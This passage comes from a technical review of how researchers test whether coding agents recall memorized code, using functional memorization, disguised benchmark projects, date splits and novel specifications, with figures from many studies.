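The 18% is the more convincing figure because exact patch lines or test details are much harder to guess, though a one-line fix could be guessed. The 65% may include a good deal of informed guessing. A good programmer who knows Django could guess that a problem with usernames lies in a file of validators, and that guess could count toward the 65%. Each round also reveals more of the description, which makes guessing easier. Chen and colleagues report no control for guessing in this experiment, such as giving the experts some issues from after the models' cutoffs, where any correct detail would have to be a guess.

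### Being able to recite code and actually doing so

These checks show what a model could have drawn on, but not whether an agent drew on it in a particular run. Cuadron and Gupta's data suggest that a model can write largely different code even when it is able to reproduce the original. Claude Opus 5.5 could reproduce 27 blocks exactly, but the solutions it had written for the requests behind them during the benchmark contained, on average, only 20% of the lines in those blocks.

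The wider comparison supports the same conclusion. Across whole requests, the changes written by all ten agents had an average similarity to the originals of 0.22 to 0.30, and agents built on models that had memorized more code didn't write changes closer to the originals. Agents also passed about as often on the requests where their changes most resembled the originals as on those where they resembled them least.

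Differences in what the model is given probably explain much of this. In the memory test, it is given the exact opening of the original code. During a run, the agent works from a newly written description and code it has already shaped in its own way, so it may never write the opening lines that would lead it to reproduce the rest. It may also have reworded what it recalled.

Cuadron and Gupta then checked whether recall raised the scores. For each model, they split the projects into those from which it had reproduced code near-verbatim and all the others, then compared how often 20-request runs ended with every test passing.

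| Model | Projects with reproduced code | Difference in completed runs, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56 | −4.6 | −17.6 to +7.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33 | +8.9 | −4.6 to +21.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 19 | −7.2 | −24.4 to +10.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 | +10.6 | −7.3 to +28.4 |

None of the four models completed the memorized projects measurably more often than the other projects. Cuadron and Gupta point out that this doesn't establish that the groups are equal, and the intervals are wide enough to include a large benefit. The comparison might have missed even a 20-point gain from memory for Opus 5.

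The grouping is also rough. The test used 407 blocks from 140 projects, or about three per project, so a project the model knows well may still be classed as not memorized. Such errors would make any real benefit from memorization look smaller. The memorized projects may also be harder or easier than the rest for other reasons.

An agent can fail to use what its model has probably seen in training. Wu and colleagues examined 30 bugs that none of the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified fixed, although the fixes were probably in the training data. In 16 cases the main problem was finding the right place in the code. One Django bug needed a change to one line of a function that returns the name of a time zone, but the agent edited a different function, in the part of Django that communicates with the database.

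An agent can also recite code that its model doesn't supply on request. Kimi K3 continued fewer than 1% of the BOBA-Bench blocks near-verbatim, and Claude Opus 5 refused a third of the requests to reproduce code, yet each recited nearly all of at least one program in the study by Ding and colleagues. The two studies used different projects, so the results don't conflict. They show that a low score or a refusal on request doesn't guarantee that an agent's next program will be free of recited code.

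To establish recall in a given run, researchers therefore need evidence from the run itself, such as the records and finished code that Muthupandiyan and colleagues examined. If Claude correctly continued gojq's source, for example, that would show that it had memorized part of another jq implementation, but not that it used that knowledge when it wrote purejq. Researchers can still use such memory tests to choose which runs to examine most closely.

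## Can recalled logic be detected when the wording has changed?

Comparing the text of an agent's code with the original, or asking the model to recite the original, can miss recall when the model has retained the program's logic but not its wording. Comparing what the two programs do can't prove recall on its own, because any two correct programs for the same specification behave alike.

Researchers therefore compare the model with a similar one that never saw the original, to test whether the model would have written the same logic without seeing it.

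### Comparing with a model that never saw the code

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) turns this comparison into a number. Researchers train many models in the same way on different random parts of a dataset, so each example is in some models' training data and missing from the others'. They then measure how well each model does on an example x:

memorization of x = average performance of models trained with x − average performance of models trained without x

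Suppose models trained on a function reproduce its logic 60% of the time. If models not trained on it do so 55% of the time, the function is easy to work out, and only 5 points come from memory. If they do so 2% of the time, nearly all of the 60% comes from memory.

Training many large models is expensive, so a study may only be able to train one of each kind. *TRAP* (2026), a study of how language models memorize private information, points out that comparing one pair gives the right answer on average if both models had the same kind of training. But any single result also depends on chance in the training and in how the researchers divided the data.

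### Three conditions for functional memorization

Meeus and colleagues applied this idea to code in June 2026. They call the model that trained on a function the target and the model that did not the reference. Both models receive the beginning of the function and write the rest. The target has functionally memorized the function if three conditions hold:

1. The target's version behaves like the original on at least 80% of the test inputs.
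2. The target's version scores below 0.75 for textual similarity to the original. The score, BLEU, measures how many sequences of one to four tokens two texts share.
3. The reference's version behaves like the original on fewer than 80% of the inputs.

The second condition excludes recitation, and the third excludes logic that a similar model would have written anyway. The formula for functional similarity is the share of inputs on which two programs agree:

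SIM(x, y) = (1/N) · Σₖ₌₁ᴺ 1[Exec(x, Iₖ) = Exec(y, Iₖ)]

N is the number of inputs and Iₖ is one of them. Exec(x, Iₖ) is everything an observer could record when program x runs on that input, including the value it returns, any error, the text it prints and the files it writes. The bracket counts as 1 if the two records match and 0 if they don't. Two programs that agree on 8 of 10 inputs score 0.8, which just meets the first condition.

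### Testing open models on real functions

Meeus and colleagues needed pairs of models that differed mainly in whether they had been trained on certain code. They found them among open models whose developers publish versions from several stages of training. For OLMo-3, for example, the reference model is the version before a late stage of training, and the target model is the version after it. The test functions come from the data used in that stage.

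Meeus and colleagues took functions of 10 to 50 lines and used a small language model to select those with distinctive logic, such as a company's pricing rules. They instructed it to reject textbook algorithms, coursework and puzzle solutions, and it kept 7% to 10% of the functions. The final sets had up to 5,000 functions each, in Python, Java, C, Rust and Go. The tested models received each function's name and parameters and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, but no description of what the function should do.

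The Claude Code agent, running Opus 4.7, then designed ten inputs from the original function without looking at the models' versions. It ran all three versions on each input and compared the records. A result counted only if the original ran on at least eight of the inputs, and those inputs together exercised 80% of its lines and produced at least two different outcomes.

Much real code can't run without a database, a website or other parts of its project. The agent built stand-ins for these and got a usable result for 90% of one set of Python functions, compared with 13% for the best procedure without an agent.

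### The commission rates

One test function calculates a sales commission. The models saw only its first line:

```python
def calculate_commission_rate(city: str, sales_volume: float) -> float:
```

The original contains rates for the Bulgarian cities of Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv. In Varna the rate is 4.5% on sales up to 500, 7.5% up to 1,000, 10% up to 10,000 and 13% above that. Nothing in the first line suggests Bulgaria or any of these numbers.

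The larger OLMo-3 target wrote a function with the same three cities, the same sales thresholds and the same four rates for Varna as the original, but organized the code differently. The original stores each threshold beside its rate and searches the list in a loop, while the target's version stores only the rates and picks one with a chain of conditions. BLEU was 0.26, so a text audit would have missed the match, but the two functions agreed on 80% of the inputs. One difference is that the original raises an error where the target's version returns zero. The reference invented flat rates for New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston and matched the original on no inputs.

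Better programming skill can't explain this result, because skill alone wouldn't give a model those rates. But the model may have learned them from a different function. The training data contained at least three others with very similar logic, so the rates may come from a widely copied exercise.

### How common functional memorization was

Meeus and colleagues found functional memorization in 0.3% to 3.4% of the selected functions, depending on the model and the dataset. The rates were 1.0% to 3.4% for OLMo-3 32B and 0.7% to 2.8% for OLMo-3 7B. Two older models, StarCoder and CrystalCoder, had rates of 0.3% to 0.5%. These figures apply only to functions with distinctive logic and to a single attempt at each.

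A text comparison missed 92% of the functions that the execution test flagged for the larger OLMo-3, and 67% of the functions that the text comparison flagged did not behave like the original. In one case, the target reproduced a request to the book site Goodreads almost word for word but replaced the secret access key with a variable name, which changed the result on every input. An audit using only one method would miss many cases.

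On C code, the larger target matched the original's behavior for about 8% of the functions, but the reference did so for 6.3%. A study without the third condition would have counted all 8% as memorized.

These figures also show that comparing a single pair of models gives noisy results. If the target alone reproduced 3.4% of the C functions, then at most 4.7% were reproduced by both models, and the reference must have reproduced at least 1.6% that the target did not. Exposure can't explain that 1.6%. The target may have forgotten some code during its later training, or which model succeeded may have been due to chance, in which case some of the 3.4% is due to chance too. The net gain from the extra training was less than 2 percentage points.

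Meeus and colleagues acknowledge another problem with the pairs. The target trained on much more than the test functions, so it may simply be better at programming. That could explain some of their examples, such as a function that limits how many requests a server accepts, using a well-known method called the leaky bucket. The target got it right and the reference got the logic backwards. On the other hand, the OLMo-3 references had already trained on some of the test code, which would hide memorization. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than the reported one.

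### Many versions of the same logic

Functional memorization was more common for logic that appeared in the training data in many forms. In the Python data for the larger OLMo-3, functions that the target reproduced in new wording had an average of 83 near-duplicates that did the same kind of thing in different text. Most other functions had an average of 14. The number of near-copies of a function's text was the best predictor of whether the target reproduced it nearly word for word. The same pattern held in all five languages.

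A plausible explanation is that a model learns the underlying rule when it sees it written in many ways, instead of memorizing the wording as it does with repeated copies of one text. But logic that many people have written may also be easier to guess, and the analysis can't fully separate these explanations. If the first explanation is right, removing only copied text from the training data will leave much of the logic behind.

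Models seem especially likely to recall the logic of well-known tools without reproducing the wording. jq, for example, has many public implementations in different languages, which would probably teach a model its logic without any one wording. This is an extrapolation, because Meeus and colleagues counted near-duplicates only within the same programming language.

### Cheaper ways to compare logic

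The execution test took the agent two to four minutes per function on average, so Meeus and colleagues also tried faster measures.

Some measures compare syntax trees, which represent code as nested parts, such as a function call inside a condition inside a loop. These measures can ignore names and layout, but a loop and a one-line expression that do the same job have different trees. Data-flow measures compare which values a program uses to calculate other values, so they can still detect similarity after some restructuring. Other measures compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from code. Code with similar meaning should get similar numbers. A language model can also compare two functions directly and rate how similar their logic is.

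The table shows how these measures scored the two commission functions. The last column gives the share of behavioral matches each measure caught across 4,510 Python functions while wrongly flagging 1% of non-matches.

| Measure | Target's commission function | Reference's commission function | Matches caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (BLEU) | 0.26 | 0.00 | 29% |
| Syntax tree | 0.14 | 0.17 | 27% |
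| Data flow | 0.47 | 0.11 | 27% |
| Embedding (Nomic) | 0.96 | 0.46 | 30% |
| Model judge (Llama 3.3) | 0.80 | 0.00 | 58% |

The syntax measure rated the function with the American cities as closer to the original than the one with the right rates. Over the whole set, comparing structure or embeddings did not work clearly better than comparing plain text. Embeddings can give two functions a high similarity score because they share a topic, even if their logic differs. In another example, the reference's function for contacting a translation service scored 0.98 although it never behaved like the original.

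The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught 68% of the matches at the same false-positive rate. Roughly four in ten of its flags would still be wrong, because only 89 of the 4,510 functions behaved like the original. The judge would find about 61 of those and wrongly flag about 44 others. For the other datasets, Meeus and colleagues report results only for Llama-based judges, the best of which caught between 26% and 41% of the matches.

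The judge also replaces only the execution test, because it estimates whether two functions behave alike. An auditor still needs an unexposed model to find out whether the similarity comes from memory.

### From one function to a whole program

Meeus and colleagues tested models that completed single functions, not agents that built systems. Their method doesn't transfer easily to a program such as purejq.

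The main obstacle is that a specification can also explain matching behavior. The models in the study had no description of the function, so a match was surprising. An agent that builds a database has a long description of what the database must do, and often tests as well. If the commission task had included the table of rates, any competent model would have reproduced them. Agreement on specified behavior is therefore weak evidence of recall, however many inputs the researchers try.

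Outsiders also have no access to an otherwise identical version of a commercial model that was trained without the program. An auditor could substitute an older model whose training ended before the program appeared, but that model might fail because it is worse at programming. A developer could instead train a copy of its model to stop reproducing the program. Meeus and colleagues tested such training as a way to prevent leaks, and every method reduced the model's general usefulness, so this copy would also be worse at programming.

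Comparing two programs part by part doesn't easily solve the problem, because an agent may divide the work differently, so that no function in its program corresponds to a given function in the original. We also can't conclude from the 3.4% figure that a model recalled 3.4% of a whole system, because an agent makes many attempts and corrects its mistakes, and its decisions in one part of a program affect the others.

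### Arbitrary details

Without an unexposed twin, the most telling evidence of recall is a detail shared with the original program that neither the specification nor the problem determines, such as an odd limit on the length of a name, an unusual response to empty input, or a bug. An agent that recalls the program may reproduce its name limit even when it rewrites all the surrounding code, but an agent that designs its own program has no reason to choose the same limit.

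One shared detail can be a coincidence, so researchers would have to count many. How strongly the matches suggest recall depends on how often independent programmers make the same choices. Suppose, for example, that a program contains 12 such details and that an independent programmer has a 25% chance of matching each. The chance of matching at least 10 is about 1 in 27,000. But if conventions in the field make each match 75% likely, the chance is 39%, and the same 10 matches are almost no evidence of recall.

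*A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* shows how easily researchers can make mistakes when looking for recalled logic in reworded code. It collected between 97 and 172 "fingerprint facts" from each of six Python projects, including unusual strings, numbers, settings and the names of outside libraries. Agents then rewrote each project nine times with a new architecture. On average, the rewrites kept 48% of the original's facts, while unrelated projects contained 13% of them, which looks like a clear trace of the original.

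But one of the researchers also wrote an independent version of each project. On a similar list of facts, these versions shared 50% with the originals, while the agents' rewrites shared 45%. Although the facts were rare among the six projects, most of them came from the task. Any face-swapping tool, for instance, needs much the same image libraries and refers to the same models.

The independent versions are a weak control because there was only one per project. The person who wrote them had also read the originals, and expanded the independent versions after seeing the first results. One exception was a tool for setting up private networks, where the rewrites shared 49% of the original's facts and the independent version shared 18%. That independent version left out part of the job, but the rewrites still led by about 26 percentage points on a module that both covered.

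These agents could see the original, so the study doesn't measure how many details an agent would recall without it. Three rewrites of the network tool by the same Claude model, with the same instructions, were 48%, 2% and 39% textually similar to the original, which suggests that an auditor should look at several runs.

### Inherited bugs

A reproduced bug seems like ideal evidence of recall, because no specification requires one. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) gives an example in which developers had corrected a faulty call, but GPT-3.5 wrote the original version when completing the code. Training data often contains both the faulty and corrected versions of a program, so a model can learn either.

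A shared bug can still have other causes. Two programmers may independently make the same easy mistake. An agent can also copy a bug from code that it reads during the run. Sun and colleagues tested this with their 20 C and C++ tasks, each set at a place where the original developers had once made a memory error. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was safe or unsafe.

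With unsafe code nearby, the share of working programs without the error fell by an average of 35 percentage points across five agents. For GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 91% to 42%. The model, including anything it had memorized, was the same in both cases, so the nearby code must have caused the difference. When three of the agents were asked to explain their faulty code, their explanations cited following a similar passage elsewhere in the project at least 75% of the time. An auditor who knew only that the old error had returned could easily have attributed it to recall.

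An agent that starts from an empty workspace has no such code to copy, so an inherited bug is stronger evidence of recall, provided the agent could not have learned of the bug from the documentation or the visible tests. In ProgramBench, an agent might notice a bug while running the original and reproduce it deliberately. E2E-SWE would suit this test better because it uses written specifications, but Ding and colleagues measured only shared text.

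No published study appears to have counted arbitrary details or inherited bugs in whole systems that agents built from a specification alone. Muthupandiyan and colleagues came closest by searching for remembered details of biology tools. But they did not compare the results with independent versions of the same tools, so we don't know how many of those details another programmer would also have chosen.

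Such a count could become more reliable if future programs contained functional canaries, which Meeus and colleagues suggest developing. These would work like the random text markers that Zhang and colleagues accept, but would mark a program by its behavior. For example, a developer might randomly choose a harmless response to a rare input before publishing the program. Researchers could then recognize that response even if an agent had rewritten every line.

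## Does performance fall when familiar names, layouts or languages are removed?

Outsiders can test a commercial model for recall by giving an agent two versions of the same task, since they can't compare the model with a copy trained without the original program. One version is familiar, and the other has new names, a new layout or a different programming language. If both require the same behavior and are equally hard, an agent that works from the specification and the code should do about as well on each, while one that relies on memory should do worse on the altered version because less of it matches what the model learned in training.

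The main difficulty in interpreting a drop in performance is that the altered task may be harder. *Reducing Token Usage of State-in-Context Agents using Minification* (2026), a study of shortening code to save tokens, turns `__get__(self, instance, owner_cls)` into `g(self,i,o)` and warns that this removes clues to the code's purpose. A programmer who had never seen the project would also find the shortened version harder to follow, so an agent's worse performance on it would not be evidence that the agent had relied on memory of the original.

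Renaming can destroy a program's logic if it is inconsistent. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) distinguishes consistent renaming from scrambling. Consistent renaming might change `user` to `row` everywhere, which leaves the logic intact. Scrambling picks a new name at each occurrence, so `user` might become `row` on one line and `limit` on the next, and a reader can no longer tell which value goes where.

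To allow for added difficulty, researchers can make the same alteration to tasks that appeared after the model was trained:

effect of familiarity ≈ drop on older tasks − drop on newer tasks

Suppose an alteration lowers an agent's score by 15 points on older tasks and 10 points on newer ones. If the alteration makes both groups of tasks harder by the same amount, only about 5 of the 15 points would come from lost familiarity.

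### Four ways to disguise a project

After their staged test of what models recalled about SWE-bench Verified, Chen and colleagues disguised the benchmark's projects in four ways:

1. A language model rewords the issue, and a second model checks that the new text still contains everything essential.
2. A program replaces the names of the project's own files, modules, classes and functions.
3. Another program changes the order of functions and classes within files.
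4. An agent rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same, bug included.

Django, for example, has a class called `QuerySet`, which represents a collection of database records. The renaming program splits the name into `Query` and `Set` and replaces these with `Ledger` and `Suite`, so the agent sees `LedgerSuite`. `Query` can also become `Ledger` in other names, so related names still look related. The agent sees only the new names, and a translator restores the original names in its commands before they run. Python's own names and those of outside libraries stay the same.

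The reordering and rewriting apply only to files or code that the reference fix changes. Chen and colleagues kept an altered project only if it still contained the bug and passed the tests that the original passed.

The table shows each model's normal score and how many percentage points it lost under each change:

| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal score) | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
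| Issue reworded | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Names replaced | 7.4 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Definitions reordered | 1.6 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Code rewritten | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| All four | 8.4 | 11.2 | 6.0 |

A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, fell 14.4 points, from 56.7% to 42.3%. Chen and colleagues ran it only on the 300 issues with the strongest signs of leakage, where a larger drop is expected. The overall range of 6.0 to 14.4 points therefore combines results from two sets of issues, and the range on the full benchmark is 6.0 to 11.2 points.

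Of the four changes, replacing names lowered performance the most for all three models in the table. With all four changes in place, GPT-5.4-mini took 76% more actions per issue and DeepSeek-v4-Flash took 116% more. For both models, over 80% of the extra actions went to exploring the project by moving between folders, searching, reading files and running small experiments. Less than a fifth went to editing and testing.

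In one Django issue, a method that Django generates automatically overwrote the user's own version. In the original project, the agent searched for `get_.*_display` in `django/db/models/` and found the faulty code at once. In the disguised project, the same code was in `storage_engine/object_models/entries/` and the method's name followed the pattern `render_%s_label`. The agent took 217 actions instead of 37 but submitted the same fix. It could evidently solve the problem without the familiar names, but they had saved it most of the search.

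These results alone don't show whether performance fell because the names were unfamiliar or because they made the task harder. `QuerySet` is a helpful name even to someone who has never used Django, while `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting software. Some of the drop could come from names that would mislead any reader.

### The same disguise on newer issues

Chen and colleagues therefore applied all four changes to 110 issues from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that regularly adds new issues. All 110 appeared after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, the only model in this test.

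| GPT-5.4-mini | SWE-bench Verified | Newer issues |
|---|---|---|
| Score, original | 46.8% | 17.27% |
| Score, disguised | 35.6% | 17.27% |
| Increase in actions | 76% | 8% |
| Increase in text read (input tokens) | 255% | 22% |

The score on newer issues did not change, although the agent worked somewhat harder. Taken at face value, this means the whole 11.2-point drop on the older issues was due to familiarity. It is the study's best evidence that the drop isn't just due to added difficulty.

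The unchanged score is imprecise because GPT-5.4-mini solved only about 19 of the 110 issues. If the disguise had lowered its success rate by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer, and chance could hide a loss of that size. The few newer issues it could solve may also have been simple and required little searching.

The difference in effort is more convincing because it includes every issue, solved or not, but project size could explain part of it. Chen and colleagues found that the disguise added more work in widely used, long-standing projects. They attribute this to familiarity, but such projects also tend to be large, and uninformative names make large projects harder to work in.

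### Supplying the missing facts

Researchers can also test whether an agent lacks knowledge or ability by giving it the facts it would otherwise have to remember. For *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) invented four software libraries and asked models to update code from version 1 of each to version 2. Each task had 12 requirements.

In 154 trials, the models had only a description of the task, with no files or tools, and met none of the 12 requirements. In another 300 trials, the prompt also included the list of changes and the source files, and the models met at least nine requirements in 299 trials and all 12 in 213. The failures in the first set were therefore due to missing information rather than a lack of ability.

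Mohammadi and colleagues also tested the update of a real library, Pydantic, which checks data in Python programs. They replaced Pydantic's names but kept its behavior, and again withheld the files. In 66 of 70 trials, across seven model families, the models passed the same 24 of 79 tests. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that the models failed the same tests because they had memorized the same library. But those 24 tests may be the only ones a program can pass without the new names, in which case models that had memorized different things would also fail the same tests.

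If an agent's score falls after renaming and recovers when the agent is given a list of the original names, losing those names caused the drop. But the list would restore both the names' meaning and their familiarity, so researchers would still need newer tasks to determine which one mattered.

### Rewriting code but keeping its names

Agents' performance falls only slightly when researchers rewrite code but leave the important names alone. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) made random changes to the projects behind 54 issues from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. The 14 types of change included swapping the two branches of a condition, splitting a piece of text in two, and adding code that never runs. They renamed only local variables, which exist inside a single function.

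Each agent ran 20 times on the original project and once on each of 20 altered versions, to separate the effect of the changes from ordinary variation between runs. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, each ran in two different agent tools on both benchmarks. The average drop in performance was at most 6.7 points and was statistically significant in 6 of the 16 combinations of model, tool and benchmark. Some agents also took up to 9.9% more steps.

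These small drops are consistent with what Chen and colleagues found for reordered and rewritten code. Memory may still have mattered, because the agents could recognize the projects by their file, class and function names, and the changes targeted only about 7% of the lines in a typical project.

Even the drops that occurred may have had nothing to do with memory. Some of the added code was a decoy, such as an unused method with a name mentioned in the issue. Any programmer who searched for that name would have to rule out the decoy. When a project contained too many decoys, agents often noticed and restored the original files.

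### Naming the buggy file without seeing the code

An earlier approach withheld the code instead of disguising it. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing. The models couldn't look at the project or list its files, so they could name the right file only by using the issue's text, drawing on knowledge of the project, or guessing.

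OpenAI's o3 did best, with 76% on SWE-bench Verified. Liang and colleagues compared this with results on 245 issues they collected from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy and pandas. They report a top score of 53% on these issues, but their chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude Opus 4.

About a quarter of the issues in each of these Python sets mention the file's path, so Liang and colleagues also reported results without them. These are o3's scores:

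| Issues | All issues | Without paths or imports in the text |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Rest of SWE-bench (sample) | 69% | 63% |
| Mostly newer issues, same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Other popular projects | 55% | 47% |

The most informative comparison is between older and newer issues from the same projects. In the last column, o3 scored 20 points lower on the newer issues than on SWE-bench Verified, and only a further 3 points lower on issues from other projects. General knowledge of Django's layout should help with old and new issues alike, so much of o3's advantage on SWE-bench Verified seems to come from exposure to the older issues or their fixes.

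The issues in SWE-bench Verified may also be easier to locate in the code, because engineers chose them partly for their clear descriptions. That selection can't explain why o3 still scored 63% on SWE-bench issues outside Verified. But newer issues may involve newer files, which would be unfamiliar to a model that knows only an older version of the project.

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, repeated the test with two Claude Sonnet models and, in a second version, gave them a list of the project's files. They compared SWE-bench Verified with SWE-rebench and with BeetleBox, another collection of bug reports. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

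| Issues | Named every edited file, text only | Named at least one, text only | Named at least one, with file list |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65% | 73% | 84% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17% | 35% | 87% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12% | 34% | 74% |
| BeetleBox | 12% | 43% | 69% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasize the first column, where the model did more than five times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on BeetleBox. If fixes in the other collections involve more files, naming all of them is harder, and the ratio exaggerates the role of memory. The second column mostly avoids this problem, and the gap there is still at least 30 points.

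When the model was given a file list, the gap shrank, and it did slightly better on the January 2025 issues than on SWE-bench Verified. Much of its advantage without the list may therefore have come from knowing file names, which an agent with access to the project can look up. This fits the Django case, where the agent found the same fix after a longer search. These tests are good evidence of exposure, but the 76% doesn't measure how many fixes an agent would miss without its memory.

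### Requiring a different programming language

ProgramBench is one of the few studies to test how well agents build whole programs when the task is altered. To limit recall, Yang and colleagues repeated the benchmark but barred agents from using the language the original program was written in. Scores fell for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6, rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models and barely changed for the other four models.

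The rule affected the models very unequally. In the main experiment, agents could choose their language, and half of all runs already used a different one from the original program's. GPT-5.4 wrote 79% of its programs in Python, and none of the originals is written mainly in Python, so the rule could change the language of at most 21% of its programs. If the 4.2% rise is in percentage points, those programs would have had to improve by 20 points on average to account for all of it. Some of the rise is probably ordinary variation between runs.

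The two Opus models preferred Rust and Go, the languages of many of the originals, and wrote only 14% and 20% of their programs in Python. Their lower scores could mean that they were less able to recite code, but the rule also took away the languages they would normally choose, and they may write worse programs in others. Yang and colleagues suggest that some models don't reliably choose the language that suits them, so a forced change can also help. Yang and colleagues could separate these effects by applying the rule to programs newer than the models.

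A change of language blocks recitation much better than it blocks retrieval. This Go function does the same job as the first Python example in this report, which collected the names of all users over a given age:

```go
func namesOver(users []User, limit int) []string {
    var found []string
    for _, user := range users {
        if user.Age > limit {
            found = append(found, user.Name)
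        }
    }
    return found
}
```

The Python and Go versions share no sequence of twelve tokens, yet they follow the same steps in the same order. A model that remembers the Python version could write the Go version without designing anything. In a larger program, it could also carry over the data structures, the order of the checks and the handling of edge cases.

Barring an agent from using a program's original language doesn't block all recitation. Error messages, help text and tables of facts can stay the same in any language, and an agent that may not rebuild jq in C could still recite parts of gojq, a version of jq written in Go.

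### The same algorithm in another format

Maveli and colleagues varied both the programming language and the input format in AlgoREval. It turns 77 algorithms into 599 problems, using seven languages and up to four ways of describing a network. Each prompt names the algorithm, so the model doesn't have to work out which method to use.

For example, a network of three points with two links can be a list of links, each with its two ends and its length:

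```python
[(0, 1, 5), (1, 2, 3)]
```

It can also be a grid, called an adjacency matrix, with a row and a column for each point and infinity where there is no link:

```python
[[0,   5, inf],
 [5,   0,   3],
 [inf, 3,   0]]
```

For the same model and algorithm, pass rates fell by more than 10 percentage points when the same network was given as a grid instead of a list of links, even though a few lines of code can convert one format into the other. Maveli and colleagues take this as a sign of retrieval.

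The paper gives 41.2% as the average pass rate for all 15 models, but according to its own tables, that is the average for the 13 with downloadable weights. The average for all 15 is about 45.5%. None of the 15 is a frontier model. The 13 have between 7 and 34 billion parameters, and the other two are GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The best model passed 88%, so the average is weak evidence of how current coding agents perform.

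The drop isn't clear evidence of recall, even for small models. All 77 algorithms are well known, so there are no unfamiliar ones to compare them with, and the models may just make more mistakes with grids.

Another of the paper's experiments suggests that forgetting algorithms wasn't the main cause of failure. Adding a working implementation from GitHub to the prompt changed the 13 models' average pass rate from 41.2% to 40.9%. On the 219 hardest problems, it raised the pass rate from 12.9% to 16.9%. According to the paper's appendix, only 431 problems had a suitable implementation, so the full benefit may be larger. But if forgetting had caused most of the failures, seeing the algorithm should have helped much more.

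### Applying the method to whole programs

Most of these experiments test edits to existing projects, where an agent first has to find the right code. An agent that builds a database from an empty workspace has no project to search, so we can't assume that unfamiliar names would lower its score by the same 6 to 11 points. Recall of existing implementations could also matter more there, because the agent has to make every design decision itself.

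Researchers could test this by disguising the specification. For jq, they could rename the program and its functions, such as `select`, rewrite the examples, and change the hidden tests to match. They would then do the same for a similar program that appeared after the model's training cutoff.

If the score fell much more for jq than for the newer program, recognizing jq must have helped the agent. The extra drop would estimate how far the normal score overstates what the agent can do on an equally hard but unfamiliar program. The familiar names could have helped the agent recite jq's code, retrieve its logic or remember what the tests expect, and the drop would not show which. It also would not show that the agent had designed the programs it still completed.

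If the score stayed the same without the familiar names, that would be fairly good evidence that the agent wasn't relying on them to recite existing code, provided it normally scored well enough for a drop to be visible. Researchers should also compare how much work the agent did with and without the names, since it may make up for lost familiarity by searching longer, as in the Django case.

An unchanged score would be much weaker evidence against retrieval. A language that passes JSON records through a chain of filters resembles jq even if its functions are renamed, so a model could recognize the design and rebuild it from memory. To prevent this, researchers have to change the required behavior until no existing program provides it.

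## How does an agent do on a specification that has no existing implementation?

If no existing program does what a specification asks, an agent can't recall a finished solution, so a pass is much better evidence that it designed one. A novel-specification task asks for behavior that, as far as anyone knows, no public program provides. Such tasks are hard to make, because a task can be new in one respect and familiar in all the others. Researchers mainly rely on four sources of novelty:

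| Source of novelty | What is new | What the agent can still recall |
|---|---|---|
| Programs newer than the training cutoff | The finished program and its tests | Older code inside the new project, and similar older programs |
| Privately written tasks | The requested change, its solution and its tests | The public project that the task changes, and similar features elsewhere |
| Rare or invented languages | The notation and the habits of writing in it | The algorithms, and for a rare language also its documentation and some programs |
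| Familiar systems with altered rules | The altered behavior and whatever depends on it | The rest of the system's design |

Leading agents do well on some tasks that have no existing implementation. They solve about 72% of DeepSWE, a benchmark of privately written changes to existing projects, and one agent solved nearly every short problem in four rare programming languages. However, agents can still recall much of what they need for both benchmarks.

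### Tasks newer than the model

A date-based split compares a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff. If both groups are equally hard and the model scores equally well on them, it probably gained little from training on the older solutions.

Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, tested ten techniques for making generated code more readable, faster or more secure. On HumanEval+, a public set of short Python exercises, almost every technique lowered the two strongest models' correctness, in one case by 9.94 points. On programming contests held after every model's training cutoff, no technique changed correctness by more than chance could explain. The models may have remembered solutions to the exercises, and the techniques may have led them away from those solutions. But the strongest models were also close to full marks on HumanEval+, so their scores had more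 room to fall than to rise. Contest problems are also a different kind of task, so age is not the only difference.

Comparing older and newer tasks within one benchmark is fairer, because all the tasks come from the same source. *DSEffi-Bench* (Gong, Yu et al., 2026) contains 1,000 data-science problems made from questions posted on Stack Overflow between January 2021 and December 2025. For a model with a training cutoff at the end of August 2025, the problems from the last four months would be new. There would be about 67 of them if the posts were spread evenly over the five years. A model that normally passes two thirds of such problems could score 11 percentage points higher or lower on 67 of them by chance. A small difference between older and newer problems could therefore rule out a large advantage from memory, but not one of 5 or 10 points.

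A model may already know the answer to a question that was written after its training cutoff. In one of the study's examples, the task is to find the running maximum within each group of a table. The data library pandas has a built-in function for this, `cummax`, which is about ten times as fast as the general-purpose method many programmers would try. A model could know that function from old documentation.

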